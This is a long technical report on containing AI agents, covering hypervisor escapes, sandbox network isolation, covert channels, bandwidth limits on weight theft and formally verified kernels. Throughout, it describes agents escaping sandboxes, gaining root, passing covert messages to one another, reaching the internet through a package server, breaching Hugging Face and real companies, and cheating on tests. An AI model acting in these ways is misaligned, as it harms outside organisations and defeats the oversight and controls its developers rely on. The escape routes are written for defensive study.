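The flaw that crashed Dinaburg's host, Januscape, became public on 6 July 2026. It is an error in shadow paging that had been in KVM for 16 years. According to the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*, an attacker needs root in the guest, which cloud customers usually have, and a host that offers nested virtualisation. A successful attack takes over the host and every other guest on it. Arnold, writing for Ubuntu, scored the flaw's severity at 8.4 and had seen other scores from 7.8 to 9.3, partly because people used different scales.

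Google paid $250,000 for Januscape, a Linux vulnerability that lets a guest escape its virtual machine, according to a news report reposted on TagTeam (*Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes*). Such prices are a rough guide to how hard these flaws are to find. At Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest held in May 2026, the organisers paid $908,750 for 39 zero-days over the first two days (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*). That averages about $23,000 each across all kinds of software, less than a tenth of what Google paid for one virtual machine escape. VMware's ESXi, a hypervisor common in company data centres, was among the targets on the contest's last day.

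A high price no longer means the flaws are rare. In August, Hyunwoo Kim disclosed another, which he named Zapscape. According to Fikar's *Zapscape*, the flaw had been in KVM's shadow paging code since 2020 and lets a root user in the guest take over the host. The two KVM flaws in Dinaburg's final chain also involved shadow paging, although one of them could be Zapscape described differently.

In July there were no known attacks using Januscape, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement*, and The Hacker News found no sign of attacks using PwnEscape. However, a careful attacker who escaped from a virtual machine might leave little evidence.

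### How hypervisors could also be dependable

The components that Anthropic called dependable in May 2026, three months before Dinaburg's test, included its hypervisors. Its statement and his result don't conflict, because they measure different things. For any one session,

P(escape) = P(the agent tries) × P(it succeeds, given that it tries).

Anthropic's record is about the overall probability of escape in ordinary use. Dinaburg ordered his agent to escape, which made the probability of an attempt equal to 1, and then measured the probability that an attempt would succeed.

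If an agent seriously tried to escape in one session out of a million, and half of those attempts worked, a company that had run a million sessions would still have about a 61% chance of having had no escapes. These figures are invented, but they show why a clean record is weak evidence of what happens once a capable agent starts trying to escape.

Dinaburg also didn't test the hypervisors that Claude Cowork uses, which Apple and Microsoft supply with their operating systems. Models have also quickly become better at exploiting software flaws. When Carlini and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 try to turn known Firefox flaws into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when they repeated the experiment. Most of Anthropic's record dates from before it had a model this capable.

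If hypervisors have contained agents mainly because agents rarely attack them, that success is partly due to the models' training, which is a best-effort safeguard. Agents do sometimes attack the systems they run on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents exploited a recently disclosed flaw to gain root on the Linux machine beneath their test environment.

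### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Anthropic designed Claude Cowork on the assumption that the agent might misbehave and take over its guest. Two of the virtual machine's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the guest's kernel, so they would still work if the agent became root. The other four depend on that kernel, which root controls. Anthropic kept those four simple and relies on the outer two for the rest of the protection.

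Even if an agent takes full control of the guest, the only host files it finds there are the folder that the user chose to share and a folder of Claude settings. The user's passwords stay on the host. The guest gets only a token with reduced rights, which lasts for one session and can be canceled separately by Anthropic. A shared folder can be read-only, or writable without permission to delete. Until the user connects other services, the worst the agent should be able to do is damage the shared folder.

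At first, Cowork's agent loop, the program that passes the model's requests to its tools and returns the results, also ran inside the guest. Unlike Claude Code, Cowork at that stage had no outside process that could let a command run unprotected, so an injected instruction could not get a command exempted from the protection.

Cowork stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start, and Claude couldn't help diagnose the failure. Anthropic therefore moved the loop onto the host and left only code execution in the virtual machine. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still limits which files and network addresses that code can reach.

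That is true of code in the guest. But the loop now handles the model's output on the host, which makes it part of the trusted computing base, and a bug in it could do harm without any flaw in the hypervisor. Anthropic also moved the local connectors, programs that link Claude to other software on the computer, out of the guest. The virtual machine therefore no longer confines all the tools Claude uses, though it still confines the code Claude writes. The connectors were hard to audit inside the guest and tended to break when it was updated, and some had to reach databases on the host anyway. Anthropic now treats them like any other software the user chooses to install.

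Companies that tested Cowork reported that their security software, which checks the programs on each computer for signs of an attack, couldn't monitor activity inside the guest virtual machine. Administrators can export Cowork's logs afterwards, but Anthropic admits that this isn't the same as live monitoring. Live monitoring would make it easier to catch an agent that spent 12 hours looking for a way out.

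### Whether the flaws will run out

A model can't get through a boundary that has no flaw, and engineers can fix each flaw that it finds. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) therefore treats Dinaburg's test as an argument for better maintenance, with smaller hypervisors and faster patching. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders in the long run. They compare it with fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but defenders now rely on them. Defenders have an advantage because they can search their code for flaws before they release it.

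Carlini and colleagues also expect a rough transition. When they wrote, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Fixes also have to be installed before they help. In Dinaburg's second round, the fixes existed but Debian had not packaged them, in one case probably because nobody had recognised the bug as a security flaw. He now considers a distribution with rapid updates a requirement.

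The 2026 record doesn't suggest that virtual machine escapes are close to running out. Linux developers had already fixed one error in KVM's shadow paging when they learned of Januscape. According to the official description, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-53359* (2026), the earlier fix left "a similar hole". Zapscape came a month later. The developer who wrote the PwnEscape fix calls it "a defence in depth measure" and describes a fuller check that it leaves out. OpenAI's agents found more virtual machine escapes in a security exercise that autumn and sent messages from one microVM to another through the processor's cache, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Agents Demonstrate VM Escapes and Secret Cross-Sandbox Communication* (2026).

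One sign of progress is a headline in Linux Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* that calls version 7.4 of the kernel "much healthier" thanks to AI. But that version has nearly 42 million lines, and new code brings new flaws. If AI were clearing a backlog of flaws built up over decades, we would also expect a burst of discoveries early on, so a year of bad news doesn't establish how many remain.

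The number of exploitable flaws left within a guest's reach matters as much as how well defenders search for them. Suppose there are k such flaws, and defenders have an independent probability q of fixing each one before an attacker finds it. The probability that they fix all of them in time is qᵏ.

| | q = 90% | q = 99% |
|---|---|---|
| k = 20 | 12% | 82% |
| k = 2 | 81% | 98% |

Cutting the number of flaws to a tenth helps about as much as cutting the defenders' misses to a tenth. The real odds may be better than these, because defenders and attackers who use the same models will tend to find the same flaws, and because many escapes need several flaws at once. The odds get worse if the attackers have the better model.

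An operator can reduce k by removing features, without finding any flaws. A host that doesn't offer nested virtualisation is not exposed to Januscape, even if it is unpatched. Dinaburg also recommends giving an agent a fresh environment for each task and limiting how long it can run. A limit of a few hours would have cut off the run that ended in the zero-day escape, but it would not have stopped the Januscape crash, which took about an hour.

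## Network isolation

An agent needs a network connection to attack other companies or send data to outsiders, even if it has broken out of its virtual machine. If its sandbox is online, it can do both without breaking out. Operators therefore control the network separately from the sandbox, with methods that range from a list of approved websites to no connection at all.

| Method | What enforces it | What still crosses |
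|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | A proxy that compares each request's destination with a list | Anything the approved destinations let a visitor do |
| Default denial | A firewall or kernel that drops all traffic without an explicit exception | The exceptions, and traffic that internal services relay |
| Data diode | Hardware that can carry a signal in only one direction | Anything sent in that direction |
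| Air gap | The absence of any network connection | Removable drives, people, new equipment and weak physical signals |

The methods lower in the table depend less on software. A proxy has to interpret every request correctly, while a data diode works even if an attacker controls the computers at both ends. The lower methods also make an agent less useful, because it can look up less.

### Allowlists and proxies

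A sandbox with an allowlist usually has no direct route to the internet. It sends each request to a proxy, a program that forwards requests to approved destinations and refuses the rest. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy that doesn't decrypt requests can check little more than the name of the destination.

In the Claude Cowork leak, Claude uploaded documents to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service, using a key from the attacker's file. The proxy enforced its rule about addresses, which allowed the upload because the service was approved. Preventing the leak would have required a rule about accounts as well.

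Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to the company's service. The proxy passes only requests that carry the token issued to that virtual machine, so the attacker's key no longer works. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the sender's behalf. Anthropic couldn't put this check on its servers because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer. Because the proxy runs inside the virtual machine, an agent that became root there might be able to tamper with it.

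Other approved sites carry similar risks. An agent can send data out through a site that stores files for anyone, and it can reach the rest of the internet by building a relay on a site that runs programs for its users. OpenAI's agents built such a relay in May 2026, during tasks whose web access went through a service with centrally enforced restrictions. According to OpenAI, the agents found six access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. An agent used one of the tokens to set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's platform, and agents then ran a web search through it.

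Allowing an agent only to read web pages helps less than one might expect, because the address of a page can itself contain data. Even a fixed menu of pages leaks something. If an agent may request any of N pages, its choice conveys up to

log₂ N bits

to whoever runs the site. With 1,024 pages, that is ten bits per request, so 26 requests are enough to send a 256-bit encryption key.

A web address can also name one site and redirect to another, as short links do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. A filter therefore has to check every redirect as well as the first address, just as Cowork's code has to follow links between folders before it checks a path.

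### Denying everything by default

A firewall set to default denial drops all traffic unless an administrator has opened a path for it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says that the company has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. The company also asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models for hacking ability to use sandboxes with no internet access by default.

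Those sandboxes still need one exception, because the agent can't work without contacting the model, which usually runs on its developer's computers. Cowork's leak went through an exception of the same kind. Anthropic tells its testers to keep the keys for this connection outside the sandbox, where the agent can't read them.

Administrators can overlook other exceptions. For example, many networks that block web traffic still let programs look up domain names. A program can put data in the name it looks up, and the lookup may send that name to a server run by the domain's owner. A firewall may also block a container from the internet but let it contact an internal company server that has internet access.

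### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's hacking tests ran in containers without direct internet access. Agents often need to install software packages, which normally come from public websites, so OpenAI ran its own package server using the commercial product Artifactory. The containers could contact this server, which could download packages from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had tested and validated this sandbox.

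Agents were misusing the server about two months before the break-in. On 8 May, a training task required documents from the web that an agent's container couldn't reach. The agent tried to make the package server fetch them and failed, but left a file on the server. Four days later, an agent in another training run left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found these notes and wrote their own, and the server became a message board for agents that were supposed to work alone.

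By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them make the server send requests to the internet for them, and they shared the method on the message board. In late June they used another flaw to gain administrator rights on the server, and in early July their heavy use of it caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the known route to administrator rights, removed a password that the containers had shared, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again through a previously unknown flaw.

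On 9 July, an agent gained root access to the virtual machine that held its container and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the attempt. The agent then exploited the package server and connected through it. The controls worked as specified, but their rule covered only direct connections.

The agents wanted the answers to their tests. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. They reasoned that Hugging Face might host solutions. In a public dataset, one agent found 14 working credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and shared them with the others. The agents combined exposed credentials with unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, and between 11 and 13 July they:

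- ran code on 41 of the company's production workers,
- gained root on at least one of its production machines,
- downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents took less than 13 hours to get from a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

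Once online, the agents used ordinary public services as relays. They passed data through a web page screenshot service and used a public dataset to send commands to the Hugging Face workers they controlled. Blocking a few suspicious destinations would have achieved little by then.

The package server also gave agents a way to cheat on the tests directly. They replaced a trusted program image in its store with their own, so that the machine an agent had been assigned to break into would load the image and run the agent's code. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did.

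### Ruling out indirect access

The weakness is easier to see as a map. Write A → B if A can get B to send something on its behalf, or can send it to B directly. OpenAI's controls had blocked

container → internet,

but the network also contained

container → package server → internet.

OpenAI now uses technical controls to prohibit high-risk workloads from having "direct or transitive Internet access". On the map, this means that no chain of arrows may lead from such a workload to the internet. A computer can check for such chains quickly, but it will miss any chain whose arrows are not all on the map. A map based on the package server's purpose, which was to fetch packages, would not have included the arrow that the agents used. It is safer to assume, when drawing the map, that an attacker can make any service do whatever its network connection permits.

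The principle dates back to at least 1973, when the computer scientist Butler Lampson considered in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* how to stop a program from passing on the data that a customer gives it. One of his rules was that any untrusted program called by a confined program must also be confined.

OpenAI removed the package server from the research environment. High-risk workloads may now use only a service that supplies cached web content, and only when a specific task requires it. OpenAI approves fetching live pages through that service case by case, and only for workloads that are not high-risk. Two separate sets of network controls apply to high-risk workloads, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster. OpenAI aims to leave few ways out, if any, even for agents that take over an entire cluster.

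Agents can attack the cache too, and something has to fill it. If the cache can contact the internet and has an exploitable flaw, the map may again contain the chain that the new rule forbids. The rule is deterministic, but somebody has to establish that it holds for each service on the map.

The agents must also be unable to change the controls, which is Anderson's condition that a program must not be able to tamper with its monitor. On 19 July, agents with administrator rights over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure created new public entry points to it, which may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI has since added controls that are meant to stop a workload from changing its own network boundary.

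### Environments connected by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found a simpler kind of failure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes its review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model reached the internet and broke into a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected, and the two that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the break-ins.

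An outside partner, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines online, and neither company knew. The models could therefore reach the internet without finding a flaw in the sandbox. In one incident, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data. In another, it published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour.

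In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It occurred in January, during the same partner's tests. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access, and found no further cases as serious as these.

The prompt's false claim that the model was offline may have made matters worse, because it gave the model some reason to think that a company it could reach was part of the exercise. Anthropic largely accepted this explanation in July but withdrew it in September, when it concluded that the models had favoured readings of the evidence that let them continue. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now asks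 testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that the model can't.

It still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A case with deliberate internet access supports this view. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a live internet connection, its normal practice for hacking tests. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute has since dropped the practice. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations in October, after finding that Claude had submitted forms and bypassed restrictions on real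 websites.

In its August guidance, Anthropic tells testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, and to have the model itself try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Such tests can prove that an environment is open but not that it is closed, because there may be a route that nobody tried. Even so, trying to load an ordinary web page from inside Irregular's environments would probably have exposed the mistake.

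A successful check also goes out of date. OpenAI warns that unrelated changes made over days or weeks can combine to open a gap. It is developing tools that use its own models to test the isolation regularly.

### One-way links

A data diode is a network link that carries data in only one direction, and no configuration error can reverse it. In a common design, an optical fibre has a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so it can't send anything back, whatever software runs there. The guarantee depends on the hardware, on someone having installed it the right way round, and on there being no other link between the two sides.

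A power station can use an outward diode to send sensor readings to its head office, and no one on the office network can send commands back through it. A military network can use an inward one to import files without letting secrets out. Each diode protects only against traffic in the direction it blocks, so malicious software can still enter the military network through the inward diode.

Ordinary internet connections don't work over a data diode, because they rely on the receiver confirming what it gets. The sender has to transmit without confirmation, often with extra data that lets the receiver repair errors. The larger problem for an AI agent is that it can't request anything, so someone outside has to predict which packages and documents it will need.

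If OpenAI had supplied its package server only through an inward diode, no flaw in the server's software would have let the agents pass a request to the internet, so they could not have reached Hugging Face by that route. They could still have taken over the server and used it as a message board. OpenAI would also have had to choose the packages in advance or copy a very large collection of them.

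### Air gaps

People have to carry data in and out of an air-gapped system. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, is the best-known program to have crossed an air gap. It targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where the control systems had no internet connection. It could spread on USB drives, using a previously unknown Windows flaw that ran its code when someone viewed a drive's contents. At the plant, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing operators normal readings.

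Removable drives have carried malware across other air gaps. In 2008 an infected flash drive brought a worm into the US military's classified networks. In 2021 the security company ESET reviewed 17 known sets of malware for attacking air-gapped networks and found that all of them used USB drives. In 2024 it reported that a group called GoldenJackal had used such tools against a European government organisation over the previous two years.

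These attacks exploited the need to move updates and files onto an isolated computer and results off it. The gap itself held, since no data crossed it over a network. An operator can ban USB drives, but then has to find another way to move that data.

We have more evidence about attackers getting into isolated networks than about an AI agent getting out of one. Stuxnet's developers couldn't count on sending it instructions once it was inside the plant, so they had to build everything the sabotage required into the program beforehand. A capable agent behind an air gap could work out its next step as it went. It would still need a way to send something out, and its own work provides one. If a company has an isolated agent write software, someone will eventually carry that software to a connected computer, along with anything the agent has hidden in it.

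An air gap also has to enclose the model. An agent whose model runs in the developer's data centre needs a connection to that data centre, so the company would have to run the model on its own isolated hardware.

### Covert channels

Lampson's paper also explains why confinement is hard to complete. In his setting, a customer gives confidential data to a program that someone else owns, and the program may leak the data to that owner. The system can forbid the program from writing the data to a file the owner can read. But the program could also hide the data in something it is supposed to send, such as the bill for its services.

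Information can also leak through covert channels, which nobody intended to carry information at all. A program that can't send messages can still signal a second program one bit at a time. It can open and close a file in a pattern while the second program repeatedly tests whether the file is in use. Or it can alternate between heavy and light use of the processor while the second program measures how much its own work slows down.

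Two programs can communicate through almost anything that one can affect and the other can observe. The defender has to find every such channel in the system, because the programs need only one. The defender can't simply remove them all, because many are also useful in normal operation. For example, programs share a processor because giving each its own would be expensive.

After OpenAI rebuilt the package server, its agents stopped writing notes in files and put their messages in folder names instead. The names are meant to organise packages, but any agent that could create a folder could use its name to leave a message for others to read. The agents later developed a protocol on this channel, with categories, direct messages and a way to settle conflicts. Other OpenAI agents have since sent messages between microVMs through the processor's cache, which doesn't require shared files.

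Physical effects can also carry data across an air gap. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have sent up to 8 bits an hour between two nearby computers by changing the first computer's temperature, and about 4,000 bits a second by flickering a computer's disk-activity light in view of a camera or light sensor. Both methods require malicious software on the isolated computer and a receiver close by, and none of the malware that ESET reviewed used a similar method.

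Security engineers often settle for making covert channels slow. The US Department of Defense's 1985 criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book, classed a covert channel of more than 100 bits a second as fast and one of less than one bit a second as acceptable in most settings. At one bit a second, a program could leak a 256-bit key in just over four minutes but would need about 250,000 years to leak a terabyte.

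### Limiting the rate

That difference makes rate limits attractive for protecting a model's weights. If S is the amount of data a thief needs and R is the most that can leave per second, the theft takes at least

T = S / R.

One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits. Sending it at one megabit (10⁶ bits) per second takes 8 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 93 days.

The limit works without any judgement about content. A thief can encrypt the weights, cut them into pieces or disguise them as answers to customers, and in t seconds no more than R × t bits will leave. This holds for every possible input, so a rate limit is a deterministic safeguard, on these assumptions:

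- All data leaves through the limited link. Someone who walks out with a hard drive avoids the limit, and so does a thief who finds a second copy of the weights elsewhere.
- The thief can't raise the limit.
- The limit applies to the total. Ten links with a megabit per second each would cut the time to about nine days.
- The thief needs the full terabyte. Storing each weight with a quarter of the bits would cut the time to about 23 days, usually with some loss of quality.

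Even then, the guarantee covers only a delay. Someone still has to discover and stop the theft within the 93 days, and discovery is best-effort.

A limit that protects weights also does little for smaller secrets. The agents in the Hugging Face incident took one private file of 731 megabytes and another of 16. These are the times that different secrets would need at the example's rate and at the Orange Book's threshold for a fast covert channel:

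| Secret | At 1 megabit per second | At 100 bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | Under a millisecond | 2.6 seconds |
| 16-megabyte file | 2 minutes | 15 days |
| 731-megabyte file | 1 hour 37 minutes | Nearly 2 years |
| 1 terabyte of weights | 93 days | About 2,500 years |

Crouse (2025) reports in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that Anthropic announced bandwidth limits on 22 May 2025, as part of the stricter protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4. The limits were meant to help Anthropic's security systems spot and block unusual outbound traffic. Anthropic called them preliminary and expected to lower them over time until a thief would struggle to finish the theft before being detected. Its accompanying report presents the security measures as protection against non-state attackers.

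OpenAI's list of new network protections includes "volumetric detection", which raises an alert when an unusual amount of data leaves the network. Without a fixed cap on outgoing data, this safeguard is best-effort, because someone who steals data slowly enough can avoid triggering the alert.

The main practical difficulty is that an AI company has to send data out to earn money. Rinberg and his co-authors say upload limits can work because model weights are very large and text is small. But a popular service produces a lot of text. A company that sent its customers a terabyte a day would need a limit of at least 93 megabits per second. A thief who used all of that capacity could take a terabyte model in a day, but customers would notice because they would get no answers. A thief who used 1% of it would need 100 days and might go unnoticed.

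Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* predicts that the servers running a laboratory's most powerful model will have to send out, over the model's lifetime, a total amount of data that is probably at most a few orders of magnitude larger than the model itself. If that ratio were 1,000 and the model were in use for a year, a thief would need about 1.2% of the outgoing capacity to steal the weights within a month.

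The company can make stealing the weights harder by setting the cap close to its normal traffic. A thief who doesn't want to slow down the service can then use only the small amount left over. Compressing the text before it leaves would allow an even lower cap, because text compresses much better than weights do.

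## Formally verified components

A bandwidth cap, firewall, hypervisor or permission check is reliable only if the hardware and software that implement it work as designed. Testing can find flaws in them but can't establish that none remain. Formal verification can do that, within limits. Researchers and companies have used it on a few small components that keep untrusted programs apart, including a kernel and part of a commercial hypervisor.

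### What a proof covers

Take a function that returns item i from a list of n items, which the computer stores as a[0] to a[n − 1]. Reading past the end of a list is a common security flaw, because the neighbouring memory may hold a password. The function therefore checks i first:

if 0 ≤ i and i < n, return a[i]; otherwise refuse.

The specification is that the function never reads outside the list, whatever whole number i is. The proof has two cases, which together cover every i. If i passes both comparisons, it lies between 0 and n − 1, so a[i] is in the list. If i fails either comparison, the function reads nothing. Testing every 64-bit value of i instead would take about 585 years at a billion values per second.

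If the programmer had left out the first comparison, i = −1 would pass, because −1 is less than n, and the function would read the memory just before the list. A tester who tried only large numbers would miss the mistake. Anyone attempting the proof would be unable to complete it, because the first case needs i to be at least 0 and nothing in the program ensures that.

The specification needs as much care as the program. If it requires only that the function never read outside the list, a function that rejects every request satisfies it. To exclude that function, the specification must also require that the function return a[i] whenever i is in range.

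For a larger program P with specification S, let B(P) be everything that P can do on a mathematical model of the computer, and B(S) everything that S allows. The theorem is

B(P) ⊆ B(S).

Engineers can then study the specification instead of the code. If no behaviour the specification allows skips a permission check, no behaviour of the code does either. This works for safety properties, but confidentiality needs a further proof that compares runs with different secrets.

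A person or an AI model writes the proof in the language of a proof checker, such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean. The checker accepts a step only if it follows from the rules of logic and earlier steps, so people don't have to trust the proof's author. They still have to trust the specification, the model of the computer and the checker, and all three have contained mistakes in real projects.

### seL4

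seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that contains only what can't run anywhere else. In its 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, it divides up memory and processor time and lets programs call one another. File systems, network software and device drivers run on top as ordinary programs. Small size isn't enough by itself, since Heiser notes critical vulnerabilities in three commercial microkernels, but it makes a proof feasible. The proof has several parts:

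1. Functional correctness, which researchers completed in 2009. The kernel's C code does what its specification says and nothing more. This rules out buffer overflows, crashes and many other standard kernel flaws.
2. Security. The specification enforces integrity (a program can't change data without authorisation), confidentiality (it can't learn data without authorisation) and availability (it can't stop other programs from using their resources). Combined with functional correctness, these properties hold for the C code too.
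3. Binary correctness. A processor runs machine code, which a compiler produces from the C code, and compilers have bugs. A separate tool proves that seL4's machine code means what the earlier proofs assumed about the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

In seL4, a program can request the use of a piece of memory or contact another program only if it holds a token for it, called a capability (unlike the Linux feature of the same name). The kernel never takes memory for itself after it starts. To have the kernel create something, a program must supply the memory from its own share, so it can't use up another program's.

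These guarantees depend on how the system is configured. If an operator gives two programs write access to the same memory, the kernel will correctly let each overwrite the other's data. For some configurations, the seL4 project offers a verified start-up program that reads a description of which programs may access what and provably sets up the system to match. This removes one source of the misconfigurations that often let agents out of containers, though someone still has to write the description correctly.

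The first proof of functional correctness took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines for each line of code. The 11 person-years exclude work on the reusable tools, and the collection of proofs has since grown to well over a million lines. According to Heiser, careful conventional engineering for critical systems costs about as much and provides no guarantees. He also says the effort grows with the square of the specification's length. At that rate, a specification ten times as long would take about 1,100 person-years. Splitting a system into k separate modules could at best reduce the effort to 1/k, but a microkernel's functions depend on one another too much to split.

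The seL4 proof has important limits for running AI agents. It covers only a single processor core, while servers have many, and a multi-core proof is still in progress. It assumes that the hardware works as its manual describes and that the boot code and assembly code are correct. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) puts the assembly code at about 600 lines. The proof also doesn't rule out leaks through timing. Some processors lack some of the proofs. For example, the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm chips was still unfinished in March 2026.

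Within those limits the record is very good. The project reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009, despite continuous use and hundreds of tests for every change. Its developers have found defects in the multi-core version and in the support for Intel's virtualisation features, both of which are unverified. They have also found small defects in every kind of code or hardware behaviour that the proof assumes to be correct. The same people wrote the verified and unverified parts, so the difference is hard to explain by skill alone. In 2021 the US defence research agency DARPA invited visitors to a hacking conference to take over a drone that ran seL4, and nobody succeeded. AI models were then far less capable of finding flaws than they are now.

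An agent that needs Linux can run it in a virtual machine on top of seL4. Each virtual machine has its own copy of the software that imitates its devices, and that copy has no access to other virtual machines. If an agent takes over this software, the kernel still confines the agent.

### Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS has applied the same approach to servers it rents out. Its Nitro Isolation Engine has been in general use since June 2026 on servers with the company's Graviton5 processors. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi calls the result the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, though the proof covers one component of it.

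According to the team's announcement, *Nitro Isolation Engine*, the engine sits beneath the rest of the hypervisor and is the only part that can reach the guests' memory, processor registers and devices. The rest of the hypervisor has to go through a small set of requests that the engine checks. In an ordinary hypervisor such as KVM, one flaw can expose every guest on the host. With the engine in place, an attacker who took over the rest of the hypervisor would still have to get past the engine to read another customer's data.

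In a summary for a 2026 conference, Chong, Dockins and colleagues describe about 330,000 lines of models and proofs in Isabelle. The proofs establish that the engine follows its specification, that operations on one guest don't affect another guest's private data, and that an observer of the system's actions learns nothing about a guest's private data beyond what the policy releases. They also rule out memory errors and crashes in the verified code.

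The proofs cover the core operations of creating a virtual machine, giving it memory, running it and shutting it down, along with part of the code that handles errors. The team hasn't yet verified the handling of attached devices or of interrupts, the signals by which devices get a processor's attention. This gap is significant because virtual machine escapes often start with devices. AWS has good conventional evidence for those parts from code review and testing, but it hasn't proved them correct.

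AWS also assumes that the hardware is correct and that the Rust compiler translates the engine's code faithfully. seL4's binary proof avoids the assumption about the compiler. AWS said at the launch that it planned to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. Outsiders who can't inspect them have to rely on AWS's description of what the theorems state.

Neither seL4 nor the Isolation Engine would have stopped the Claude Cowork leak, because Cowork's network rules had authorised the connection.

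### Flaws outside the proof

An attacker who faces verified code will look for a flaw in the parts around it, and tests of verified software suggest that those parts usually have one.

lean-zip is a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean, which is a programming language as well as a proof checker. One of its main theorems is that, for any data d smaller than a gigabyte,

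decompress(compress(d)) = d.

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an attempt to break a program verified in Lean. The author removed the proofs and documentation so that the Claude agent testing the program wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran 105,823,818 tests with randomly altered inputs. It found no memory errors in the application code but found two flaws elsewhere.

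One flaw was in the code that reads the structure of an archive file, which no proofs cover. That code accepted a size stated in the file without checking it, so a tiny archive could make the program run out of memory and crash. The other was a memory error in the Lean runtime, the C++ code underneath every Lean program. It affected every version of Lean 4 at the time. Proofs about lean-zip assume that the runtime works.

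The theorem above wouldn't have ruled out the crash even with a perfect runtime, because it covers only archives that lean-zip made itself, and an attacker makes archives by hand. On its own, the theorem would also hold for a program that returned its input unchanged.

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the original program. In 2011, researchers used a tool called Csmith to generate random C programs and look for cases where compilers translated them wrongly. They found errors in the central stages of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's verified stages. They also found errors in CompCert's unverified front end, which reads the program text. After CompCert's developers worked on these, the researchers found no more wrong translations in six years of processor time.

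In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues examined three larger verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong answers. None was in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools.

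The verified code in these studies held up about as well as its theorems predict. But 16 bugs in three systems is a substantial number, and a capable agent needs only one that it can reach. Verification reduces the number of exploitable flaws, but it does so less when the attacker can still send data to a lot of unverified code. seL4 and the Isolation Engine are better protected because everything else has to go through them. A verified library inside an ordinary program has much less protection, because a memory error anywhere in that program can corrupt the library's data.

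### When the proof checker is wrong

If a proof checker accepts a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, every other statement follows from it, including "this program is safe". Logicians call a flaw that lets this happen a soundness bug, and Lean had a series of them in 2026.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Lean and nanoda, an independently written checker, both accepted the proof, but it was invalid. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced the problem to a soundness bug in Lean's core checker, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after his report. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), recounts the incident in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*.

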